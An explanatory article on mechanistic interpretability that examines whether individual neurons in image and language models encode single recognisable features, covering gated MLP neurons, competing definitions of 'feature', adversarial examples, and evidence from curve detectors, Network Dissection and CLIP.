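# Neurons as learned features: whether neural networks compute recognisable properties of their inputs, and how far this holds for language models

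## Neurons, layers and activations

Neural networks are the programs behind today's image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers choose a network's architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Because engineers don't write the rules the network follows, they can build one that works without knowing what its intermediate steps mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training, much as a programmer might reverse engineer a compiled program.

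One working hypothesis is that neural networks learn features, which are recognisable properties of their inputs, such as "this part of the image contains a curve" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower". (Researchers disagree about the exact definition.) In the strongest form of the hypothesis, each neuron, the smallest computing unit of a network, stands for one such property. This form grew out of work on image models, notably by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons (*Zoom In*, 2020). Most researchers had given it up for language models by about 2022, but measurements from 2026 have reopened the question. The dispute depends on details of what a neuron computes and where its result goes.

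### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Their non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0.

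Without the non-linear function, fifty layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

### One number per patch, one number per token

In a convolutional network, the standard design for image models in the 2010s, a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. This produces one number per patch, and the numbers form a map of where the neuron responds. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" only for a single position in it. Using "neuron" for the whole map suits the feature hypothesis better, since a curve detector has the same weights everywhere in the image.

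Language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately. The neurons of a language model are the hidden units of its MLP layers, and each produces one number per token. A neuron can still respond to a whole phrase, such as "Eiffel Tower", because earlier attention layers may have copied information about "Eiffel" into the vector for "Tower".

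The running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back.

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP output is a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, and its term is that vector multiplied by its activation. A full description of a transformer neuron therefore has to cover both the inputs that activate it and the vector it adds.

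In a simple convolutional network, the next layer takes the neurons' activations directly as its inputs. In a transformer, later layers receive only a sum in which the contributions of thousands of neurons overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists the dimensions of several open models, which give an idea of how crowded this sum is. The last column here is the number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons per layer.

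| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Neurons per MLP layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 348,160 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 442,368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 21,504 | 1,333,248 |

Each layer of these models has three to four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The 2021 paper gives the example of a 50-layer model with the typical ratio of four, where the first 25 layers together have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

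### Gated neurons and their two poles

Older transformers used MLP neurons of the kind in the numerical example, with ReLU or a smoother relative of it. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama families use a gated design instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out in transformers. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and so computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, the "gate" and the "up":

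activation = σ(gate) × up

Here σ is a smooth version of ReLU. A common choice is Swish (also called SiLU), defined as x / (1 + e^(−x)), which stays close to x for large positive x and dips slightly below zero for negative x. The extra weights require memory and computation, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

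Activations can now be strongly negative, which is the important change for interpretability. With a gate of 3, an up of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up of −2 gives about −5.7. A negative activation adds the output vector with its sign reversed, so a neuron that promotes a word when its activation has one sign suppresses that word when the sign flips. With a gate of −3, σ(gate) is only −0.14, so an up of 2 or −2 gives an activation within 0.3 of zero.

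Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two poles as separate features, and the formula gives a good reason to. When the gate is large, σ(gate) is nearly the gate itself, so the activation is roughly gate × up. Differentiating this product shows that if the gate and the up are positive and similar in size, the activation is most sensitive to changes in the stream along the direction "up weights plus gate weights". If the up is negative instead, that direction becomes "up weights minus gate weights". In the models they surveyed, the up weights and gate weights are nearly at right angles to each other. The two combined directions are too, provided both sets of weights are about equally long, so one neuron's poles can respond to unrelated inputs. Large activations were about equally common at the two poles, and nearly all came with a positive gate.

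Sorting by the sign of the activation can still hide differences between combinations of gate and up signs. Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running the model over a large body of text and reading the neuron's top-activating examples, the passages where its activation is highest. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) collected such examples for each of the four sign combinations, using about 20 million tokens and the open model OLMo-7B. They examined a neuron in the last layer whose output vector promotes the word "again". Its gate was positive and its up negative in 67.7% of cases, and in the strongest of these the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They saw no pattern when both were positive. Both were negative in 17.3% of cases, and the strongest of these were places where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once".

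Two negatives multiply to a positive, so the readable and unreadable cases both have positive activations. The readable ones have much smaller activations, so an ordinary list of top-activating examples would have missed them. Gerstner and Schütze chose this single neuron to demonstrate their tool, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. It does suggest some caution about calling a neuron meaningless based on its top examples.

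### Why single neurons have a special status

The activations of a layer form a vector, which geometrically has no preferred axes. One could describe a layer by the activation of neuron 1, or equally well by a fixed mixture such as 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2. Any such mixture is called a direction. The non-linear function is the justification for singling out the directions that coincide with individual neurons.

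If a layer has two neurons whose weighted sums are 1 and −1, ReLU acts on each separately and gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair of sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back returns the original (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU operates along the neuron axes, so replacing them with any other set of axes would change what the network computes.

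In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis. They argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense where such a basis exists. They also argue that the basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it. For example, a network may have more features to store than it has neurons, which makes this alignment less likely.

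The residual stream has no comparable axes, because layers read from it and write to it only through weighted sums. One could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, and the network would behave identically even though all the stream's coordinates had changed. So in principle there is no more reason to expect a meaning in the stream's 17th coordinate than in a random direction. The same is true of the output of an MLP layer, which is already in the stream's coordinates. Researchers have not always distinguished this output from the activations inside the layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used MLP outputs as the baseline.

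Trained models depart from this theory somewhat. Tim Dettmers had found that a few stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, saw the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They then trained a variant without the one step in the architecture that treats coordinates unequally. The outliers remained, but rotating the trained model's stream at random hardly changed its prediction error, so the model evidently did not depend on those particular axes. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the computer happens to store the weights.

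### Interventions, circuits and learned dictionaries

Top-activating examples show what goes along with a neuron's activity, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Researchers test this by ablation, setting the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs and measuring how the model's output changes. Using zero is simpler but may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so many prefer the average. In one image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

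A circuit is a part of the network whose connected units together carry out one identifiable computation. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example of a factual recall circuit, which turns the feature "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower" into the feature "is in Paris". To check a proposed circuit, Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

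Many experiments of this kind need to measure how far a modified model's predictions have moved from the original's, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over all possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the modified one, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and some other word 0.1, and the modified model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

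The main alternatives to neurons as units of analysis are learned dictionaries, which are separate models trained to describe a layer's activity using a few active items from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero item. A transcoder has a similar structure but is trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that it can stand in for the layer. In both cases, training reduces the error while keeping the number of active items small, in the hope that each item will have a single meaning. One transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 items, of which an average of 47 are active per token, while the layer it imitates has 10,240 neurons. The imitation is never exact, and the remaining error is computation that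 the dictionary doesn't explain.

### Three separate claims

People who say that networks "learn features" may mean one of three things. The most modest claim is that networks represent properties of their inputs. Nanda takes this to mean that some function could recover the property from the activations, though the function may be unknown and its output noisy. A more specific claim is that features are directions, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a feature is present. The most specific is that each neuron is a feature, so the weighted sum has only one term, that neuron's activation.

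The neuron claim implies the other two, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose three neurons all have an activation of 1 on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", while various other phrases activate one or two of them. The sum of the three activations reaches 3 only on that phrase, so a direction identifies the phrase even though no single neuron does.

Evidence for one claim therefore need not support another. If a classifier that computes a weighted sum of thousands of activations reliably detects French text, that supports the claim that features are directions, but it is not evidence for or against the neuron claim. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream is not direct evidence about the neuron claim either, because the stream has no neurons. Researchers have also judged the two claims differently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,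 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Nanda thought the neuron claim was mostly true of InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier, but "at best only slightly true" of transformers. Measurements from 2026 have put the judgement about transformers in doubt.

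## What counts as a feature

All three claims depend on the word "feature", which has no agreed definition. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe satisfying formal definitions as elusive. Researchers use at least five working definitions, under which a feature is:

- a property of the input that the model represents;
- a property that a human can name;
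- whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron;
- a unit of the algorithm that the network runs;
- a unit that researchers can change with a predictable effect.

Candidate features differ in how abstract they are and in whether people can see them. "This token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower" is a concrete property of a piece of text. "This image is about Christmas" is more abstract, since a decorated tree or a written greeting could make it true. The hardest case is a pattern of pixels that predicts what an image shows but that people cannot see.

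### Patterns that people cannot see

The evidence for such patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people don't notice, but a classifier mislabels them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers make these mistakes because they have learned something true about their data. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as faults in the classifier.

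They define a feature very broadly, as any function that turns an input into a number. If there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

A feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.2, but changes too small to see can lower y × f(x) by 0.5 on each image. The average then falls to −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it prevents a classifier from relying on features like this.

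Ilyas and colleagues tested whether images contain features that help predict their class but that people don't notice. They used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a new label at random, changed the pixels slightly until a standard classifier gave that label, and then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the photographs would simply look mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on them was right on 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

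Some of that accuracy could have come from visible properties that were still weakly correlated with the new labels. In a stricter version, the old class determined the new one, so all dogs might be relabelled as cats. Visible properties now pointed consistently to the wrong class, but accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7%, so the slight pixel changes must have carried information about the classes.

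People may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. A possible explanation, from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), is that some non-robust features respond to small fragments of patterns that people recognise. Others may be accidents of how the dataset was collected.

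### Testing the five definitions

| A feature is... | "This token ends Eiffel Tower" | "This image is about Christmas" | Pixel pattern people cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| a property the model represents | Yes, in some models | Yes, in some models | Yes, in some models |
| a property a human can name | Yes | Yes | No, or not yet |
| what a large enough network gives a neuron | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
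| a unit of the network's algorithm | Only if later steps use the whole phrase | Only if later steps use Christmas as such | Yes, if the classifier computes with it |
| a unit one can change with a predictable effect | Depends on experiment | Depends on experiment | Shown for the pixels, not for a unit inside the network |

Nanda's glossary defines a feature as a property of an input or of part of it, such as one token or one patch of an image. Nanda adds that researchers normally mean a property that the model represents and that holds across many inputs. This usage covers "this is a dog" but not "this is that particular picture from the training data".

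The difficulty with Nanda's definition is the word "represents". A network's activations depend only on its input, so every activation, and every mixture of activations, corresponds to some property of the input, however odd. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues reject the idea that any function of the input is a feature, partly because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. To separate features from mixtures, Nanda's definition needs to explain further what it means to represent a property.

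Requiring a name that humans understand would exclude many odd mixtures, but it would also exclude too much else. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it has discovered a chemical structure that no chemist has described, that structure should count as a feature. People's expectations are also a poor guide to what networks use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by skin texture more than shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. We can name these properties, but we might not have thought to look for them.

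### Why "large enough" is risky

Elhage and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't mention human understanding: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Curve detectors appear in many vision models above a certain size, so curves are a feature. Christmas is plausibly one too, since CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has a neuron for it. Chemical structures that people don't yet know about could also qualify.

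*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and calls this definition "slightly circular". A neuron that responds to both cats and cars represents one feature, "cat or car", if the network is large enough, but mixes two features if the network is too small. The obvious sign that a network is large enough is that its neurons no longer mix features, but recognising this requires knowing what the features are.

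Considering each property separately avoids part of the problem. A property is then a feature if networks above some size N reliably have a neuron for it, and N can differ between properties. No single network has to be large enough to have neurons for every feature, which matters because Elhage and colleagues think that even arbitrarily large models could lack dedicated neurons for a large fraction of their features. They concede that this version gives little help with features that researchers have only hypothesised. If nobody can find an Eiffel Tower neuron, for example, a larger network might still have one.

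Larger networks can also split one feature into several. Nanda describes a smaller model that has one feature for characters in hexadecimal (base-16) numbers, and a larger model that has a separate feature for each of the sixteen characters. The definition does not make clear whether "hexadecimal character" still counts as a feature after the split.

If a feature is defined as something that eventually gets a neuron, then every feature has one in some network, whatever the measurements show. This definition is a reasonable guide for research, but it can't be used to test whether features line up with neurons.

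### Parts of an algorithm and things one can change

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests that features are the variables in a model's computation. Researchers have to infer them, much as physicists inferred subatomic particles. On this view, the property "the phrase 'Eiffel Tower' has just ended" is a feature if a circuit looks up the whole phrase to produce "is in Paris", but not if "Eiffel" and "Tower" each raise the probability of "Paris" separately, even though an observer could still detect the property from the activations.

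This definition is probably closest to what researchers ultimately want, but it is hard to apply because they don't know the network's algorithm in advance. The algorithm can be surprising even when the task is simple. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Researchers understood only afterwards that it used a method based on Fourier transforms.

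A more practical test is to change something inside the network and observe the effect. If researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower with that of the Colosseum, and the model then answered "Rome" instead of "Paris" when asked where the tower is, they would have good evidence of a feature. But this test alone is too broad. Swapping all the activations in a layer would have an equally predictable effect, and few people would call a whole layer a feature. The test can also miss features, because if two units do the same job, changing one may have no effect.

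Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what such experiments support. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, researchers can conclude that changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around it.

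### Vehicle and content

Some of these definitions describe a property of the input, and others describe a part of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content, as philosophers do for representations of all kinds. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

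In an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), Iwan Williams found single papers that use "feature" in both senses. Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents. The mixed usage has continued. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

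In a third usage, "feature" refers only to an item of a sparse autoencoder, as in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). That title makes sense only if the "coffee feature" is an item that someone has labelled "coffee", since a text about coffins doesn't involve coffee. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now call these items "latents" to avoid the confusion.

Researchers who use "feature" in different senses can seem to disagree when they don't. One might look for a Christmas neuron, find none, and report that a model has no Christmas feature. Another might detect Christmas with a weighted sum of a thousand activations and report that it does. Both can be right, because the model represents Christmas, but not with a single neuron. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the content and to call the vehicle a neuron, a direction or a dictionary item. The neuron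 claim is then that each neuron is the vehicle of one feature, and this can be tested.

Even with this distinction, we need a way to work out a vehicle's content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The same problem arises for a neuron that responds strongly to "coffee" and weakly to "coffins". It could represent coffee and sometimes make mistakes, or it could represent words beginning with "coff". If everything that activated a neuron were part of its content, no neuron could be wrong. Every neuron would also have exactly one feature, "any of the things that activate it", and the neuron claim would be trivially true. A useful test of the claim therefore needs a standard for what counts as a single property and what counts as an error.

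A reader of the 2024 essay replied that people more easily miss a different distinction, between features that researchers identify from statistical patterns in one layer's activations and features they identify from their effect on the whole computation. The two methods may not identify the same features.

### The case against features in general

Some researchers go further and argue that questions about features in general, such as "how many features does this layer have?", have no single answer. For example, a network might sort pictures into red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, with one layer that produces two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for squares and −1 for circles.

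The natural description has two features, colour and shape. Another has four features, one for each combination of colour and shape, with the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Exactly one of the four is active for each picture, and this description reproduces the activations perfectly. One could also treat every individual picture as its own feature. Even if an engineer had set the network's weights by hand to compute colour and shape, a learned dictionary might well contain the four features instead of the two, because fewer of them are active for each picture.

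On this view, descriptions range from lists of individual inputs, to groups of similar cases, to the variables of the computation, and all of them can be useful. Programmers often test software by dividing inputs into groups that should behave alike, and four groups of pictures could serve the same purpose here. Researchers should therefore say what computation they want to describe instead of arguing about features as such.

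The rest of the network can often narrow the choice between the two lists of features. Suppose a neuron in the next layer gives the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. It responds to shape alone, and describing it takes one feature from the shorter list but all four from the longer one. If both weights are 1, the neuron receives 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle or a blue square, and −2 for a blue circle, so with a suitable threshold it responds only to red squares. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the steps of an explanation should match the model's intermediate activations as well as its final output.

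This reply still leaves us without a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that one exists, and point out that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since a rough intervention requires less precision than a safety guarantee. Sharkey and colleagues observe that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

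The argument seems right about counting features in the abstract. It is much weaker against comparisons made for a stated purpose, such as whether neurons or dictionary items give a smaller and more accurate account of how a model completes a particular sentence. A stronger version of the argument, that there is no fixed list of features, also relies on evidence that some features are curved and that learned dictionaries are unstable.

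### Three conditions that most researchers share

Most researchers expect a feature to meet three conditions: it generalises over inputs, it can be read from the activations, and the model uses it. Nanda's glossary includes versions of all three. The last two resemble the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for when activations represent a property, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise as information, use and misrepresentation.

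A feature has to generalise. An "Eiffel Tower" feature has to work in a travel guide and in a joke, not only in one memorised sentence. The invisible pixel patterns meet this requirement, because classifiers that had learned from them did well on new photographs. A feature does not need a human-readable name, so a neuron that looks meaningless to people could still stand for one feature. Researchers often use "feature" and "interpretable feature" interchangeably, but Nanda finds it unclear whether the pixel patterns count as interpretable.

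The usual way to read a property from a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues describe many such studies between 2016 and 2019, which found a great deal of information in language models, including syntactic categories and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

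To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers ablate or replace its activations. Evidence of use is particularly strong when the result meets Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which requires the model to behave as if the input had a property it lacks after researchers insert information about that property.

Research on lying shows why we need separate tests for whether information can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it. Williams and colleagues recount that Azaria and Mitchell used probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and that they called this extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if it drives the system's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets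 to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the activations to check whether the information affected the model's outputs.

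## The view that each neuron is a feature: the case from image models

The best evidence that single neurons can generalise, carry readable information and affect a network's later steps comes from image models. Researchers have asked what individual neurons respond to since at least 2009, when Dumitru Erhan used optimisation to generate the image that most activates a neuron. Feucht and Bau recount that, in a network trained on handwritten digits, neurons in early layers responded to lines and curves in particular positions, and neurons in late layers responded to whole digits. This matched the usual account of deep learning, in which each layer combines the previous layer's features into more abstract ones.

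In 2020 a group led by researchers at OpenAI set out to study InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time, in a series of articles for the online journal Distill. In the opening essay, Olah and colleagues wrote that features correspond to directions. After thousands of hours of study, they believed the typical neuron was understandable, though in some cases another direction worked better. This was a more careful claim than "each neuron is a feature", and they already knew of exceptions, including a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

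They cared about single neurons because they wanted to interpret the weights. A weight connects two neurons, so its meaning is clear once researchers know what both neurons detect. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for cars. If each neuron had five unrelated meanings, the same weight would stand for 25 connections that nobody could consider separately. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared neurons to program variables whose names, such as "is_wheel" and "is_car", have been lost.

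### Curve detectors

Most researchers accepted that the first layer of an image model contains edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a case in between: ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, each at a different orientation. The network was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, not to detect curves.

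One kind of evidence comes from feature visualisation, which developed from Erhan's method. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation. For these neurons it always produced curves, even when the researchers also optimised for images that differed from one another. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so this is causal evidence. But it only covers the strongest responses, and a neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

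Cammarata and colleagues studied how one of the neurons, which was active in 11% of cases, responded to ordinary photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which measures each earlier neuron's contribution, and found that the neuron was responding to the curves in the images.

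Nick Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. When the neuron was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. Some of these images turned out to contain faint curves.

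The team then weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 10 on 1% of images counts as much as an activation of 1 on 10% of them. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, which seems to be the weakest part of their case because the share is so large.

Photographs contain few clear curves, so the researchers also drew their own. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but orientation mattered a lot. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded while that of the next neuron in the family grew. They also drew angles, which contain lines at the right orientations but no arc. The neurons responded to these too, and responded more strongly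 the rounder the corner was.

The drawings also showed that these neurons, like whole classifiers, are too sensitive to small changes. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

Some independent support comes from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested an image model with shapes previously used to study V4, an area of the brain's visual cortex. Some of the model's units fitted an existing account of how V4 neurons respond to curved outlines.

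### Reading and rewriting the weights

The weights also show how the network computes the curve detectors' responses. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Each earlier neuron connects to a curve detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. If the two neurons detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence that short pieces of curve lie along one longer arc. Earlier neurons that detect the opposite orientation have negative weights, and the whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next.

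In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same team tested this account by building curve detectors with weights chosen by hand. These detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained network's neurons did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a harder test than describing the neurons in words, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably have produced different responses. The trained neurons could still have some further function on unusual images, since they also have many small weights that the researchers don't understand.

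Neurons in later layers that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as inputs, so the network uses them. The team also found curve detectors in every image model it examined in detail.

The team also found neurons that nobody had predicted, which weakens the suspicion that they found curves only because they were looking for them. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They make sense in retrospect, because this contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Another neuron looked like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles, until its top examples showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant.

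The cup neuron is a good reason not to call a neuron polysemantic too quickly. But a researcher who keeps trying new descriptions may eventually find one that fits by accident. Weights and drawn stimuli are useful partly because they can show that an appealing description is wrong.

### A car from wheels and windows

A neuron deeper in InceptionV1 detects cars. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to windows in the upper part of the patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. A weighted sum lets a layer detect an object from its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that windows at the top add 2, wheels at the bottom add 2, and the neuron always subtracts 3. Windows or wheels alone give −1, which ReLU turns into 0, but together they give 1.

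In InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads, several layers have separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. These neurons respond to images that look quite different, but "dog head" describes all of them. A neuron can therefore respond to varied images without being polysemantic.

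The car circuit contains one of Olah and colleagues' best examples of a meaningful neuron, a clean car detector, but it also leads to a case where the neuron view fails. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog is present if the two rarely appear together.

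### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Studying a few neurons carefully doesn't show how common such neurons are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to measure this, by comparing every neuron in a layer with a fixed list of visual concepts.

Feucht and Bau describe how the method worked in a later study of a scene classifier. A separate model marked where each concept appeared in a set of images. For each neuron, the researchers took the regions where its activation was in its top 1% and measured how well those regions matched the ones marked for each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron picks out 100 pixels, a lamp covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. In later layers, this procedure found neurons for objects and parts such as planes, heads and fur.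 Neurons that matched a concept better also tended to matter more to the classifier's accuracy.

The same researchers applied the method to a network that generates pictures of churches. When they set twenty "tree" neurons to zero, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. Activating "door" neurons made the network draw extra doors, but not in the sky. These neurons have the effects that their labels suggest. But it took twenty neurons to remove that many tree pixels, which does not fit well with the idea of one neuron per feature.

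In the 2017 study, Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether there is anything special about neurons. They rotated a layer's activations at random, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of many. The mixtures matched fewer concepts than the neurons had. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the mixtures should have matched about as many.

This is good evidence that people don't find a meaning in just any direction they are shown, since the same procedure did worse on the random mixtures. But random mixtures are a weak comparison. Directions chosen by a learning procedure might match more concepts than the neurons do, which the rotation test did not measure.

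A fixed list of concepts can also mislead. The procedure matched one neuron in InceptionV1 to "cat", although the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* dropped the list and asked people to describe the image regions that most activated 17,000 neurons in seven models. Free descriptions can be much more specific, but the paper asked people what the regions had in common, which encourages them to name something even when the regions share little.

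### CLIP and the Christmas neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons in CLIP that respond to ideas that, unlike a curve or a wheel, have no typical appearance. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". CLIP's training probably encourages this, because a model that matches pictures to captions has to connect images that look different but mean the same thing.

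The team classified a random sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% each had several clear meanings, and 6% made no sense to them. These are the researchers' own judgements of a small sample, but they suggest that most neurons in this layer are interpretable.

Goh and colleagues found a family of holiday neurons in CLIP, which respond to a holiday's name, decorations and other trappings. Images of the same holiday can look very different, since a decorated tree and a written Christmas greeting have almost no pixels in common. But the Christmas neuron that they discuss in their text, which they call "Christmas/Ass", is one of their examples of a neuron with more than one meaning. Another example responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

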